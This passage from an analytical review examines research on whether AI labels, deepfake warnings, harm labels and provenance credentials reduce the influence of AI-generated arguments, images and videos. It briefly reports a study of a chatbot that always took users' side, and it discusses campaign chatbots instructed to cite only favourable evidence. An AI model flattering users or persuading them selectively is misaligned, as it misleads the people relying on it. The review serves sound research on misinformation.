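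In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make things up. This passage lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the passage. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence.

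Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not make them much less sure that they had been in the right.

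The gap between the warnings' effects on trust and on influence in that experiment is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The confidence intervals for how right people felt include reductions of up to 0.20, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings may have reduced the chatbot's influence by about as much as they reduced trust in it.

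A small fall in trust should produce an even smaller fall in persuasion. Suppose an argument would raise a reader's support for a policy by 12 points if she were certain of its facts, and that she moves in proportion to her trust. With trust at 80%, she moves 9.6 points. If an AI label cuts her trust to 75%, she moves 9.0. A survey of a thousand people would usually detect the five-point fall in trust but would miss the 0.6-point change in persuasion, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's comparisons have a standard error of about 1.2 points. On this account, labels do reduce persuasion, but too little to matter much for a single reader.

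Readers also use different information to answer the two questions. The label bears directly on the author's trustworthiness, but a question about the policy reminds readers of the reasons they have just encountered, which the label doesn't remove. With the flattering chatbot, the warnings didn't change how understood people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues think its influence may work through that feeling.

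Ratings can also understate a warning's effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning halved persuasion without significantly lowering trust in generative AI, so anyone measuring only trust would have concluded that the warning failed.

### Older research on speakers

These results seem surprising given a long tradition of research in which the speaker matters a great deal. In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Students learned the facts equally well either way, but far more of them changed their opinions when they trusted the source.

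Four weeks later, the difference had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. Psychologists call the delayed growth the sleeper effect, and usually think it happens because people remember a claim after they stop connecting it with its source. Later researchers could reproduce it only under particular conditions, mainly when a strong reason to distrust the source came after the message. Still, it is a reason for caution about any notice that works at first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, asked for opinions straight after the conversation, so neither study shows whether the protection lasts.

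The persuasion itself may also be weaker outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the results of a field experiment.

People who are paying attention to an argument are influenced less by who is making it. In 1981, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played students a recorded case for a compulsory final exam. Students who expected the exam to be introduced the following year, when they would have to take it, responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who were told it would be introduced in ten years responded mainly to whether the case came from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a high school class. Theories built on such findings hold that people weigh arguments when they have the motive and ability to do so, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's standing.

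This may help explain why AI labels do so little in experiments. Gallegos and colleagues paid people to read a short, factual message on one subject, which encourages them to focus on the arguments. Someone scrolling through a feed is less attentive and might rely on a label more, but careless readers are also the most likely to miss the label.

Ballot and colleagues mention a rival theory that people who care about a subject treat the source as evidence alongside the arguments. This would fit their COVID result, though they offer it only as a hypothesis.

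Political parties are among the strongest cues. In experiments published by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in 2003, students judged a welfare plan largely by which party supported it, even when its contents went against their own ideology. People can also associate a chatbot with a party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, in conversations with 2,144 Americans. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced the correction's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who saw it also wrote more and argued more.

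The experiments differ in many ways, so the table below is a guide to which notices had an effect and not a ranking.

| What people learned about the speaker | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An "expert AI" wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change |
| The partner is an AI, or an "expert" | Boissin and colleagues | No significant difference |
| The partner is an AI, or a human (COVID-19) | Ballot and colleagues | Human label nearly twice as effective |
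| The campaign's chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Any change smaller than 3.7 points |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | About half |
| The AI will try to change your mind (conspiracy theories) | Costello and colleagues | No substantial reduction |
| The chatbot leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |

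People respond to sources mostly when they learn something about the speaker's loyalties or aims. They usually learn little about either from the label "AI" alone.

### When ignoring the author is a mistake

Whether readers go wrong by ignoring an AI label depends on what they have to take on trust. An argument can require very little trust. If someone argues that colleges earn money from their athletes and therefore owe them a share, a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premise without knowing who wrote the argument.

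In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of them containing a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, the fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a label naming a human author. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label. The human label misled readers in this study, and they would have judged the fallacious comments better by ignoring who wrote them.

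Unlike an argument, testimony depends on its source. When someone writes "I have nursed on this ward for twenty years, and the new rota is dangerous", the reader's only reason to believe it is that a particular person was there. If a language model made up the sentence, the sentence is worthless as evidence, and a reader who sees the AI label and believes the story anyway has made a mistake. Gallegos and colleagues did not test testimony, but they expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal and human in style.

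Most political persuasion consists of facts that readers could check but seldom do, so they depend on the author not to invent them. In the Gallegos experiment, the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand, so participants could safely trust the AI's text, but they had no way of knowing that. Spearing and colleagues used a deliberately misleading article, and their readers were just as indifferent to whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human.

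The reader also depends on the author not to pick facts that all point one way. Suppose that studies of a policy favour it 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, and that a reader starts out undecided, at 50%. If five studies chosen at random all favour the policy, she should be about 88% confident that it works, since each study multiplies the odds by 1.5 and 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. If a campaign's chatbot instead picked the five from several dozen studies, it could have found them whether or not the policy works, so they should leave her at 50%. In both cases, every study is real and every citation is correct. Even if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the speaker is picking studies this way, she should move only to about 52%, because a speaker who picks is much more likely than a random sample to produce five favourable studies.

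The British chatbot's claims were mostly accurate, so users had little reason to think its facts were false. But it was instructed to lead with the most compelling evidence, and the intent disclosure gave users a good reason to discount those facts as selective. This doesn't prove that halving the effect was the right correction, since some of the chatbot's reasoning deserved to persuade them.

Selection may also explain why announcing a speaker's aim did so little to protect conspiracy theories from rebuttal. A sound explanation of how a building collapsed without explosives directly answers the belief that it could not have, and the speaker's agenda doesn't make the explanation weaker. But there are good reasons both for and against building more housing, so a speaker can mislead by giving true reasons for only one side. Orchinik and Rand similarly caution that their warning may work differently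 on factual beliefs than on contested political questions.

An AI label does not help readers detect one-sided arguments, because a chatbot that presents both sides carries the same label as one that a campaign uses to present only one side. Article 50 requires the label in either case. The EU's separate rules on political advertising require the sponsor's name, but they do not cover chatbots.

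## Labels on images and videos offered as evidence

Readers can weigh the reasons in a written argument, but a video of a missile strike is evidence of a strike only if a real strike caused the pictures. In early March 2026, days after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, count it among hundreds of AI-generated videos that spread on X during the war. Someone could have made the same clip whether or not any missile had landed, so it was not evidence of what happened in Tel Aviv.

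Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a local official takes bribes, and then sees a video in which he admits it. If she knows the video is genuine, she might raise her estimate to 95%. If she knows it is a deepfake, she should stay at about 10%, because a forger could just as easily have picked an honest official. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is fake, her estimate should be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10%, or 27%.

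An accurate AI label should therefore matter much more for a recording than for the written arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested, where it made no measurable difference. In experiments, labels on images and videos usually lower belief, so premise (3) of the sceptic's argument fails for this kind of content. However, the labelled images and videos keep much of their influence.

### AI labels and harm labels

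*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared AI labels with harm labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One picture seemed to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. Some posts had no label, and the others had a small banner below the picture. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After unrelated questions meant to take their minds off the label, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

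In October, a label saying that AI had generated the picture lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24). This effect is small. A randomly chosen person who saw the label would be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who saw none about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 and a "False" label, which mentioned independent fact-checkers, by 0.23, although the difference between the "False" and AI labels was not statistically significant.

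For the December experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues built their labels from two parts. One described the picture either as generated by AI or, more vaguely, as "edited or digitally altered". The other warned that the picture could mislead people. The label that combined the AI description with the warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which means that a person who saw it would be more sceptical than a person who didn't about 59% of the time.

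The 0.34 and 0.14 figures come from different experiments, so they do not show that the warning more than doubled the label's effect. The averages that Wittenberg and colleagues give for December imply that the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 and the warning alone by about 0.21. Adding the warning to the AI statement therefore lowered belief by about a further 0.11, roughly half the warning's effect alone.

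The two parts probably overlap because people already read an AI label as a warning. On average, participants said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, including the labels that described only how the picture was made.

The plain AI label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, reducing it by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In October, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People also share pictures for reasons other than believing them. Someone who passes on an image of Joe Biden as a Buddhist because it is funny has the same reason to share it after learning that it is fake, though the friends who receive it may take it seriously.

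These were stated intentions in a survey, and real behaviour may differ. As one sign of this, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites two 2026 studies in which engagement fell for AI-labelled content. Wittenberg and colleagues also did their fieldwork when generative AI was new to many people, and some participants said they had missed the banner at first.

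The choice between the two kinds of label matters because platforms are adopting the plain AI label. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that people who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Facebook and Instagram must label them as synthetic (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). The rule covers a harmless picture of an invented street as well as a faked arrest.

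In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether they believed the claims in 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made pictures. For false claims with AI pictures, people correctly rejected 84.9% when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not, so the label prevented about one mistake in six. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims that came with an AI picture. Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't test for this effect because every picture in their experiments was misleading.

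Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants treated the label as a verdict on the claim and did not examine the claim more closely. Across all posts, including those with unlabelled pictures, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group that saw no labels.

A harm label can avoid this problem because it goes only on content that somebody has judged to be misleading. It can also go on misleading content that has nothing to do with AI. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so an accurate AI label would not apply to the rest. But somebody has to investigate a claim before applying a harm label, whereas software can apply an AI label as soon as it reads a watermark or a signed record.

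The advantage of harm labels is not well established outside Wittenberg and colleagues' data. In *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for false pictures about climate change or immigration on 1,018 people in the Netherlands: AI labels, fact-check labels, and community notes, which are corrections written by a platform's users. Across both topics, the remedies did not differ significantly in effectiveness. For immigration alone, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. This may be partly because a note has room to explain what is wrong with a claim.

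The overall result from Weikmann and colleagues does not contradict the American one. An experiment needs about 800 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. If they divided their participants among the three remedies, each group had at most about 340 people, too few to reliably detect an effect that small or to rank remedies whose effects differ by less than that.

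### A confession that viewers knew to be fake

A label may have little effect on belief because people missed it or doubted it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made the warning hard to miss and then asked viewers whether they believed the warning. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. The second is the most informative because it included both an unwarned group and a control group.

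Participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, and watched a one-minute video of him in a bar, apparently filmed in secret, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script, in which software had replaced the actor's face with another man's. A control group saw the real recording with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

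The control group's average was −0.29, from 48 people. The table gives the averages for the others, with the number of people in brackets.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 (37) | 2.18 (39) |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 (40) | 1.49 (39) |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 (34) | 1.29 (38) |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. With the specific warning, it raised the average by 0.91 points, to 0.62. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence.

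That is a far larger effect than any AI label had on written arguments, but the groups were small. The 95% interval for the remaining 0.91 points is about 0.2 to 1.6, so the warning may have left anywhere from less than a tenth to two thirds of the influence.

The other two experiments had results consistent with this one but do not allow the same calculation. In the first, viewers who had received the specific warning averaged 0.87 and a control group averaged −0.40, but there was no unwarned group. For the third, Clark and Lewandowsky used generative AI to make a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Warned viewers of this deepfake averaged 1.04 and unwarned viewers of the real recording averaged 2.00, but there was no control group.

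People who doubt a warning can reasonably give the video some weight, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, 47 people had seen one of the two warnings before the deepfake and thought it was fake. Their average was 0.43, which was 0.72 points above the control group's, and 21 of them gave the content of the video as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

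This is the best evidence that people keep relying on information they know to be false, but "know" may be too strong. The group appears to include everyone who answered "maybe yes" or higher when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake should still be somewhat more suspicious of the person shown confessing than someone who has heard no confession.

A harder problem is that John Carter is a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, a design Clark and Lewandowsky call a "nested fiction". They accept that it may have left participants unsure how to treat the video as evidence. Participants may have answered as a film audience would, judging a character's guilt by what happens on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that no participant's written explanation suggested this confusion, but that is only modest reassurance, since someone playing along with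 the story would probably have explained their answer in its terms.

Wrongly telling viewers that the real recording was a deepfake lowered perceived guilt from 2.18 to 1.29 (right-hand column of the table), so a corrupt official would benefit from getting a genuine recording flagged. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered perceived guilt, to 1.49, although it did not make people more inclined to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

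Clark and Lewandowsky's participants also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Among the 28 people in the second experiment who received the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, 71% cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 43% cited the warning. The researchers collected their data between 2022 and 2024. Video generators now leave fewer defects, so viewers will find it harder to confirm a warning by looking and may believe it less often.

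### Why the influence outlasts the warning

Psychologists have long known that discredited information keeps affecting people's judgements after they read a clear correction. They call this the continued influence effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults and about 250 people per condition, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*.

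Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. All but the control group then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. Some first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false. In both experiments, the warning made viewers think Whittaker less guilty, but they still thought him clearly more guilty than the control group did.

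Spearing and colleagues also tested whether the warning would work better with a less credible witness. In the first experiment they gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented witness more reliable. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners notice the flaws of synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

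In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Discrediting her reduced the video's influence. That left less influence for the warning to remove, so the warning had a smaller effect for the fraudster than for the doctor. Together, the attack and the warning cut the video's influence by only about half, compared with the doctor's testimony shown without a warning. Spearing and colleagues don't recommend such attacks as a remedy, since the person shown in a deepfake never said the words and may be one of its victims.

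If the video is fake, the woman accused nobody, so it should not matter whether she is a doctor or a fraudster. Yet the published test statistics imply that her reputation still clearly influenced people who had received the warning. Some will have doubted the warning, while others seem to have kept treating the accusation as something a witness had said.

Spearing and colleagues explain this with a mental model, the story that a person builds to make sense of an event. The accusation puts a driver in that story. A warning removes him without naming a replacement, and because people are uncomfortable with a gap in the story, they keep relying on the accusation. On this account, a correction would work better if it identified the real culprit, which an AI label cannot do. Provenance data might supply a true replacement in one common case, when a forger has altered a genuine video and a record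 or fingerprint leads back to the original.

The warning may also address the wrong problem. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians they attacked. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same false claims in plain text. If the claim alone does much of the damage, viewers can dismiss the footage as fake and still remember the allegation.

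A notice about the footage does less than a rebuttal of the claim. In 2025 experiments with a misleading ChatGPT article, Spearing and colleagues found that the article's influence disappeared entirely only when readers received both a warning about AI and a later rebuttal.

### Reputations

John Carter and Christian Whittaker are invented, so viewers had no earlier opinion of them. Michael Hameleers and colleagues used real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes the experiments, in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over a week in 2021.

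Some participants saw a genuine political address, and others saw a deepfake made to clash with the politician's public image. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme speech against immigration. Some participants read tips on spotting false news beforehand, and others read a point-by-point fact-check straight afterwards.

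Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among people who had supported them, because opponents already thought little of them. The fact-checks made viewers believe the deepfakes even less but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The tips given beforehand had almost no effect.

A viewer may accept that Pelosi never praised the rioters and still feel some of the dislike that the clip aroused. A correction can retract a specific claim about what she did, but lower regard for her is not a belief about what she did. The failure in the bribery experiment was different, because people there were answering a factual question and gave the fake some weight as evidence.

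The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring about a single clip, but participants saw it in an experiment, without other people repeating it. Among the Americans, seeing the video twice increased the harm. The clips also had visual glitches and used voice actors, and the speeches were wildly out of character, so viewers had good reason to doubt them before any fact-check. A subtler fake might be more believable, which would give a fact-check more to correct.

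### Labels compared with advice in advance

These experiments used different labels, pictures and questions, and their results differ accordingly. In the meta-analysis *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, pooled similar research, covering 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels on average modestly reduced how credible people found AI-generated misinformation. But the effects varied so widely with the medium, the design and the context that the IPIE advises against relying on labels alone.

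IPIE was more hopeful three years earlier. Its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023) drew on 43 experiments from 18 articles and found growing scientific agreement on two remedies, content labels and corrective information. But it dealt with misinformation in general, and a label that reports a fact-checker's verdict is more useful than one that states how the content was made.

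In the 2026 analysis, information that people receive before they see misleading content worked best. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the IPIE, put its effect at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Most of the labels that Wittenberg and colleagues tested had effects inside or close to that range, from 0.14 for the plain AI label in October to 0.34 for the combined one. The main advantage of advance information is therefore that it works more consistently, and a well-worded label can have as large an effect.

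The IPIE calls this information "corrective", but it often doesn't correct any particular claim. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe short explanations of how AI systems produce content, reminders that the systems make mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy. Similar measures did poorly in the experiments on influence. The tips in the Pelosi and Buma experiments changed almost nothing, and the warning about AI errors in Spearing and colleagues' 2025 study did not protect readers from the article's influence.

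Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. The IPIE's figures measure how credible people find misinformation, so a reminder that made viewers doubt every video equally would look like a success. The general warning about deepfakes had something like this effect on viewers of John Carter's real confession.

The IPIE also found that people have become more sceptical of visual misinformation over the years, while more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka attribute this scepticism to people having seen crude fakes, such as pictures of people with seven fingers. Current generators rarely make that mistake, but the published experiments mostly tested older ones. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while the technology changes in months. People may be looking for the wrong signs, and a viewer who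 sees five fingers on each hand may trust a fake more as a result.

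## What readers infer from credentials and from missing labels

Viewers who can no longer spot fakes by visible errors such as extra fingers might look for proof that a picture is genuine. Signed credentials offer something close to that, and publishers hope that displaying them will earn trust. Readers respond to credentials, but they often infer more than the credentials support. They also draw conclusions when a label is missing.

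### Credentials on genuine news pictures

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2024 experiment with 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant saw mock-ups of news previews on a phone, three from a widely trusted outlet in their own country, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as *The Sun*. Each preview had a headline, an opening paragraph and a genuine photograph. Under the photograph there was either nothing, a Content Credentials logo, a panel with details such as the source, date and place, or a longer panel that also described how the outlet had verified and edited the picture.

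Participants then rated how much they generally trusted information from the outlet on a seven-point scale. Compared with no credentials, the logo raised trust by 0.13 points, the short panel by 0.29 and the long panel by 0.50. The less trusted outlets scored about one point below the trusted ones, so the long panel's effect was about half the size of that gap.

Some of this is reasonable, because an outlet that publishes the origin of its pictures gives critics something to check, which an outlet that faked its pictures would want to avoid. But the credentials covered only the photograph, while the question was about the outlet's information in general. A reader who distrusts *The Sun* is probably thinking more of its stories than of the source of its stock photographs. Participants also rated the outlets' pictures as fairer, less biased and more accurate, by up to 0.77 points, although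 a date and a place are poor evidence about bias.

Participants had no way to check the details either. Trattner and colleagues made up facts about a photograph when they could not find the real ones, and they used the same placeholder text in every section on edits. This sensibly kept the mock-ups comparable, but it also means that a detailed-looking panel was enough to raise trust. A publisher with a false record could presumably have gained as much trust.

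The gain in trust would probably be smaller outside an experiment. Trattner and colleagues displayed the panels prominently, while C2PA advises designers to show a small icon first and the full record only on request. The closest match in the experiment is the logo alone, which raised trust by 0.13 points overall but did not raise it among Americans.

The less trusted outlets gained slightly more than the trusted ones, by about 0.05 points for each added level of detail. This could help a careful newspaper with an undeserved bad reputation. But an outlet can sign every photograph correctly and print false stories around them, and nothing in the experiment suggests readers would withhold the extra trust from it. If every outlet signed its photographs, the panel would no longer help readers choose between outlets.

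The BBC's own figures are more favorable. Trattner and colleagues cite a study in which Content Credentials on the BBC website increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. Those shares are hard to interpret without knowing who took part, because people who volunteer to try a publisher's new feature are likely to be interested in it already. Other BBC research suggested that a simple label might work better than a detailed one, whereas in the larger experiment the longest panel earned the most trust in all three countries. The BBC also found larger gains among people who did not use its news, but Trattner and colleagues found slightly larger effects on ratings of the pictures among an outlet's regular readers.

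The British government is trying credentials too. In *Content Credentials*, published on 6 October 2026, Government Communications said it would test the technology on some digital content over the following weeks. Readers, journalists and fact-checkers can put a file through a free tool, such as Adobe's Inspect, to see who made it, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel. This is a good use of a signature, because someone who doubts that a video came from a ministry can use the signature to check.

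However, the announcement also presents credentials as a way to verify that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way". A signed record lists edits, but somebody still has to judge whether any of them are misleading.

### Damaged credentials on honest pictures

Files lose parts of their history in ordinary use, so readers will also meet credentials that are incomplete or broken. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how such credentials affect readers, with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants went through a mock Twitter feed of nine posts twice. Each time, they rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it. In the second round, every item had an icon that opened its history.

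The history helped when it exposed a deception. Each participant saw two composites, pictures assembled from several images to mislead people. Once participants could look up the original images, their trust in the composites fell by about 0.7 points.

For about half the participants, Feng and colleagues also marked some histories as "incomplete" or "invalid". An incomplete history means somebody edited the file in a program that doesn't support the standard. An invalid one means somebody tampered with the record. Some honest items carried these marks, and the researchers compared their ratings with those from participants who saw the same items with an ordinary credential. An honest news article lost 0.48 points of trust when its history appeared incomplete. Another lost 1.13 points when its history appeared invalid, and an honest video lost 0.81.

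Feng and colleagues concluded that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the image. One participant wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Another praised the colour change for indicating a problem with the image, when it indicated a problem with the record. Participants still rated their understanding of the interface at 4.11 out of 5. The researchers had deliberately not explained the marks, because platforms often introduce new notices without a tutorial.

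Some of the lost trust was reasonable. If most honest files kept a valid record, then tampering would be fair evidence that somebody had something to hide. A suspicious reader would usually be right, and the honest article in the experiment would be an exception. But innocent editing produces incomplete records all the time, so the drop of nearly half a point for those records is hard to justify. It also gives an attacker an easy way to discredit a genuine photograph, by passing it through software that breaks its history. These results support the advice of Young and colleagues to keep weak signals out of public displays.

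Feng and colleagues also found a smaller effect, in which ordinary credentials earned about 0.08 points more trust in feeds where other posts had damaged credentials than in feeds where every credential was in order. People seem to have judged a post partly by the marks on the posts around it, which raises the question of how they judge a post with no mark.

### Implied authenticity

Implied authenticity is the tendency to treat unlabelled content as genuine because other content carries labels. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became slightly more likely to believe headlines that had none. This "implied truth effect" was about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself.

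Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for the same effect with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered with AI. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

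Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much (0.057 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). On the 0-to-1 scale, the rise was a statistically significant 0.024 for authentic photographs and a non-significant 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to show whether these two figures differ.

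If labels mainly make people more confident in authentic photographs, implied authenticity is a benefit. It does harm when unlabelled fakes gain credibility, and the evidence for that is weak here.

Implied authenticity is also a reasonable inference. Half of the pictures in the control group's feed involved AI. In the labelled groups' feeds, the labels identified three of the six AI pictures, which left three among nine unlabelled pictures, or 33%. A participant who knew this should have become about 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled picture was authentic. Participants' ratings rose by the equivalent of two points. Some caution made sense because they didn't know how many AI pictures had escaped a label, but the effect was far smaller than the facts of the experiment would have justified.

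*It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which seeing labelled synthetic images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought later, unlabelled synthetic images were human-made. The researchers' explanation is that the labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general, and these two effects cancelled out. This explanation is less certain than the near-zero total, because separating an effect into opposing influences takes stronger assumptions than measuring the total. If it is right, either effect could be stronger on a real platform. For example, unlabelled images could seem more authentic once people get used to labels and the general scepticism wears off.

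The German figures allow a rough estimate of when labels would do more harm than good. If a label lowers belief in an AI picture by 0.09 and each unlabelled AI picture gains between 0.011 and 0.019, labels lower average belief in AI pictures only when the platform labels more than about 11 to 17% of them. This threshold is low, and the true one may be lower, since a feed with few labels would probably produce a weaker implied authenticity effect. For AI pictures alone, incomplete labelling is probably still better than none.

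### Labels as verdicts on the claim

The larger problems arise when people use a label about a picture to judge the claim beside it. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, six of the 12 claims shown with AI pictures were true, as were six of the 12 shown with human-made pictures. A correct AI label therefore gave no information about whether a claim was true, and participants would have done best to ignore it when judging the claims.

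They used it anyway, doubting true claims that came with labelled pictures and accepting more false claims that came with human-made ones. The researchers measured the net result using sensitivity, a score of how well people separate true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone picking the true claim out of a pair would have been right roughly 63% of the time without labels and 61% with them. The loss is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but lawmakers introduced labels partly to fight disinformation, so labels should produce a gain.

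Koltermann (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate" in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, an article published by CISPA, the German research centre where Höltervennhoff works. But participants who saw labels were no more inclined overall to call claims false than those who did not. They doubted labelled posts more and unlabelled posts less.

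It is less clear why people became more receptive to false claims with real photographs. They may have assumed that the platform labels all false content, so unlabeled posts had passed a check. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a genuine photograph. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the remedies differ. Readers who misunderstand the label need to be told what it covers, while distracted readers need a reminder that most deception doesn't require AI.

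In another group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made pictures had one. These participants also followed the labels. Among posts with AI pictures, they rejected fewer false claims and accepted more true claims than the correctly labelled group did, as people would if they took the label to mean that the claim was false.

Participants relied on the labels without having much faith in them. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said afterwards that they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 48.9% thought that some human-made pictures had been labelled by mistake. The questions were leading, as the researchers admit. Still, readers may use labels as a shortcut even when they suspect that the system has gaps. Of the participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms.

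The harm to true claims may be small for now, because few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough such posts, so they made them by rewriting the captions of false posts with AI pictures. The harm with human-made pictures is more immediate, since people already use out-of-context photographs to deceive.

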